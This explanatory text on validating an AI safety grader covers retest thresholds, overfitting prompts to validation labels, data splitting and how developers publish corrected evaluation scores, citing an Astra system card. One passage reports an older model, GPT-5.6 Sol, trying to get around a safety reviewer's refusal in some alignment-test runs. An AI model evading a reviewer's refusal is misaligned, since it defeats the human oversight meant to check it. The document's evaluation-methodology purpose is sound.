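A team can allow for retests if it makes every attempt stricter. To keep the total risk of a false pass at 5% over three attempts, it can limit the risk on each attempt to about 1.7%. In the test against a minimum of 0.78, that raises the number of violations needed per attempt from 149 to about 216. A team may also discard a failed result if it finds a fault in the test, such as labellers using an outdated guide. It should then check the tests the grader passed for the same fault, so that it doesn't discard only failures.

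### Tuning on the validation labels

Teams usually start repairing a grader by reading the violations it missed and rewriting the prompt to catch them. If they then test the new prompt on the same violations, the score will be too high, because they chose the wording to suit those examples.

Even choosing between prompts has this effect. Suppose ten prompts all have a true sensitivity of 0.78, and a team tests them on the same 100 violations and keeps the best. If their errors were unrelated, the chosen prompt would score about 0.84 on average. Prompts for the same model tend to miss the same violations, which reduces the effect, but with a correlation of 0.5 between their results, the chosen prompt would still score about 4.5 percentage points too high on average.

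Zhang and Yang fitted a simple score conversion on 24 anchors and found that it transferred very poorly to other proposals. There, it slightly widened the average gap between Qwen's versions and made the gap between Gemma's many times wider.

The team can avoid repairing and retesting the grader on the same data by dividing the fresh sample before anyone studies the misses. With 300 labelled violations, it could use half for the repair and leave the other half unread until the retest, keeping all replies to the same prompt in the same half. If the repaired grader fails the retest and the team reads those misses too, the second half also becomes tuning data, and the next attempt needs newly labelled examples.

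### Publishing the correction

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how a developer can revise published evaluation results. OpenAI released the report on 3 September and on 22 September revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, which tests answers to health questions, "to correct for a misconfiguration in the previous evaluations". This notice appears in a dated change log and again above the table of scores, where readers are most likely to need it. OpenAI doesn't describe the misconfiguration or give the earlier scores beside the new ones, so readers can't tell from the report whether a grader failed or how large the error was.

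On the same day, OpenAI published results from slightly updated versions of five alignment tests. It kept the original results and ran the new versions on Astra and older models as well as the newly released ones. In one test, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a safety reviewer's refusal in 5% of runs on the original version and 7.3% on the updated one. Astra made no attempts in either. Because the same Sol model was tested on both versions, the difference between 5% and 7.3% does not reflect a change in the model.

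OpenAI's blog post announcing Astra was harder to follow. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the post. It first listed Astra's hallucination rate as 4.2%, then as 2%, and by the next evening as 4.2% again. OpenAI told Forlini it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of the available model's performance. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, said companies that revise scores should report what changed in the assessment.

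In the worked example, a useful correction would raise the 1 April estimate from 18 to 24 violations per 10,000 outputs and explain that the grader missed more violations after the 10 March filter change. It would also withdraw the claim of fewer than 20 violations per 10,000, specify whether the new figure comes from re-grading or from a corrected estimate, and leave the original figure visible.
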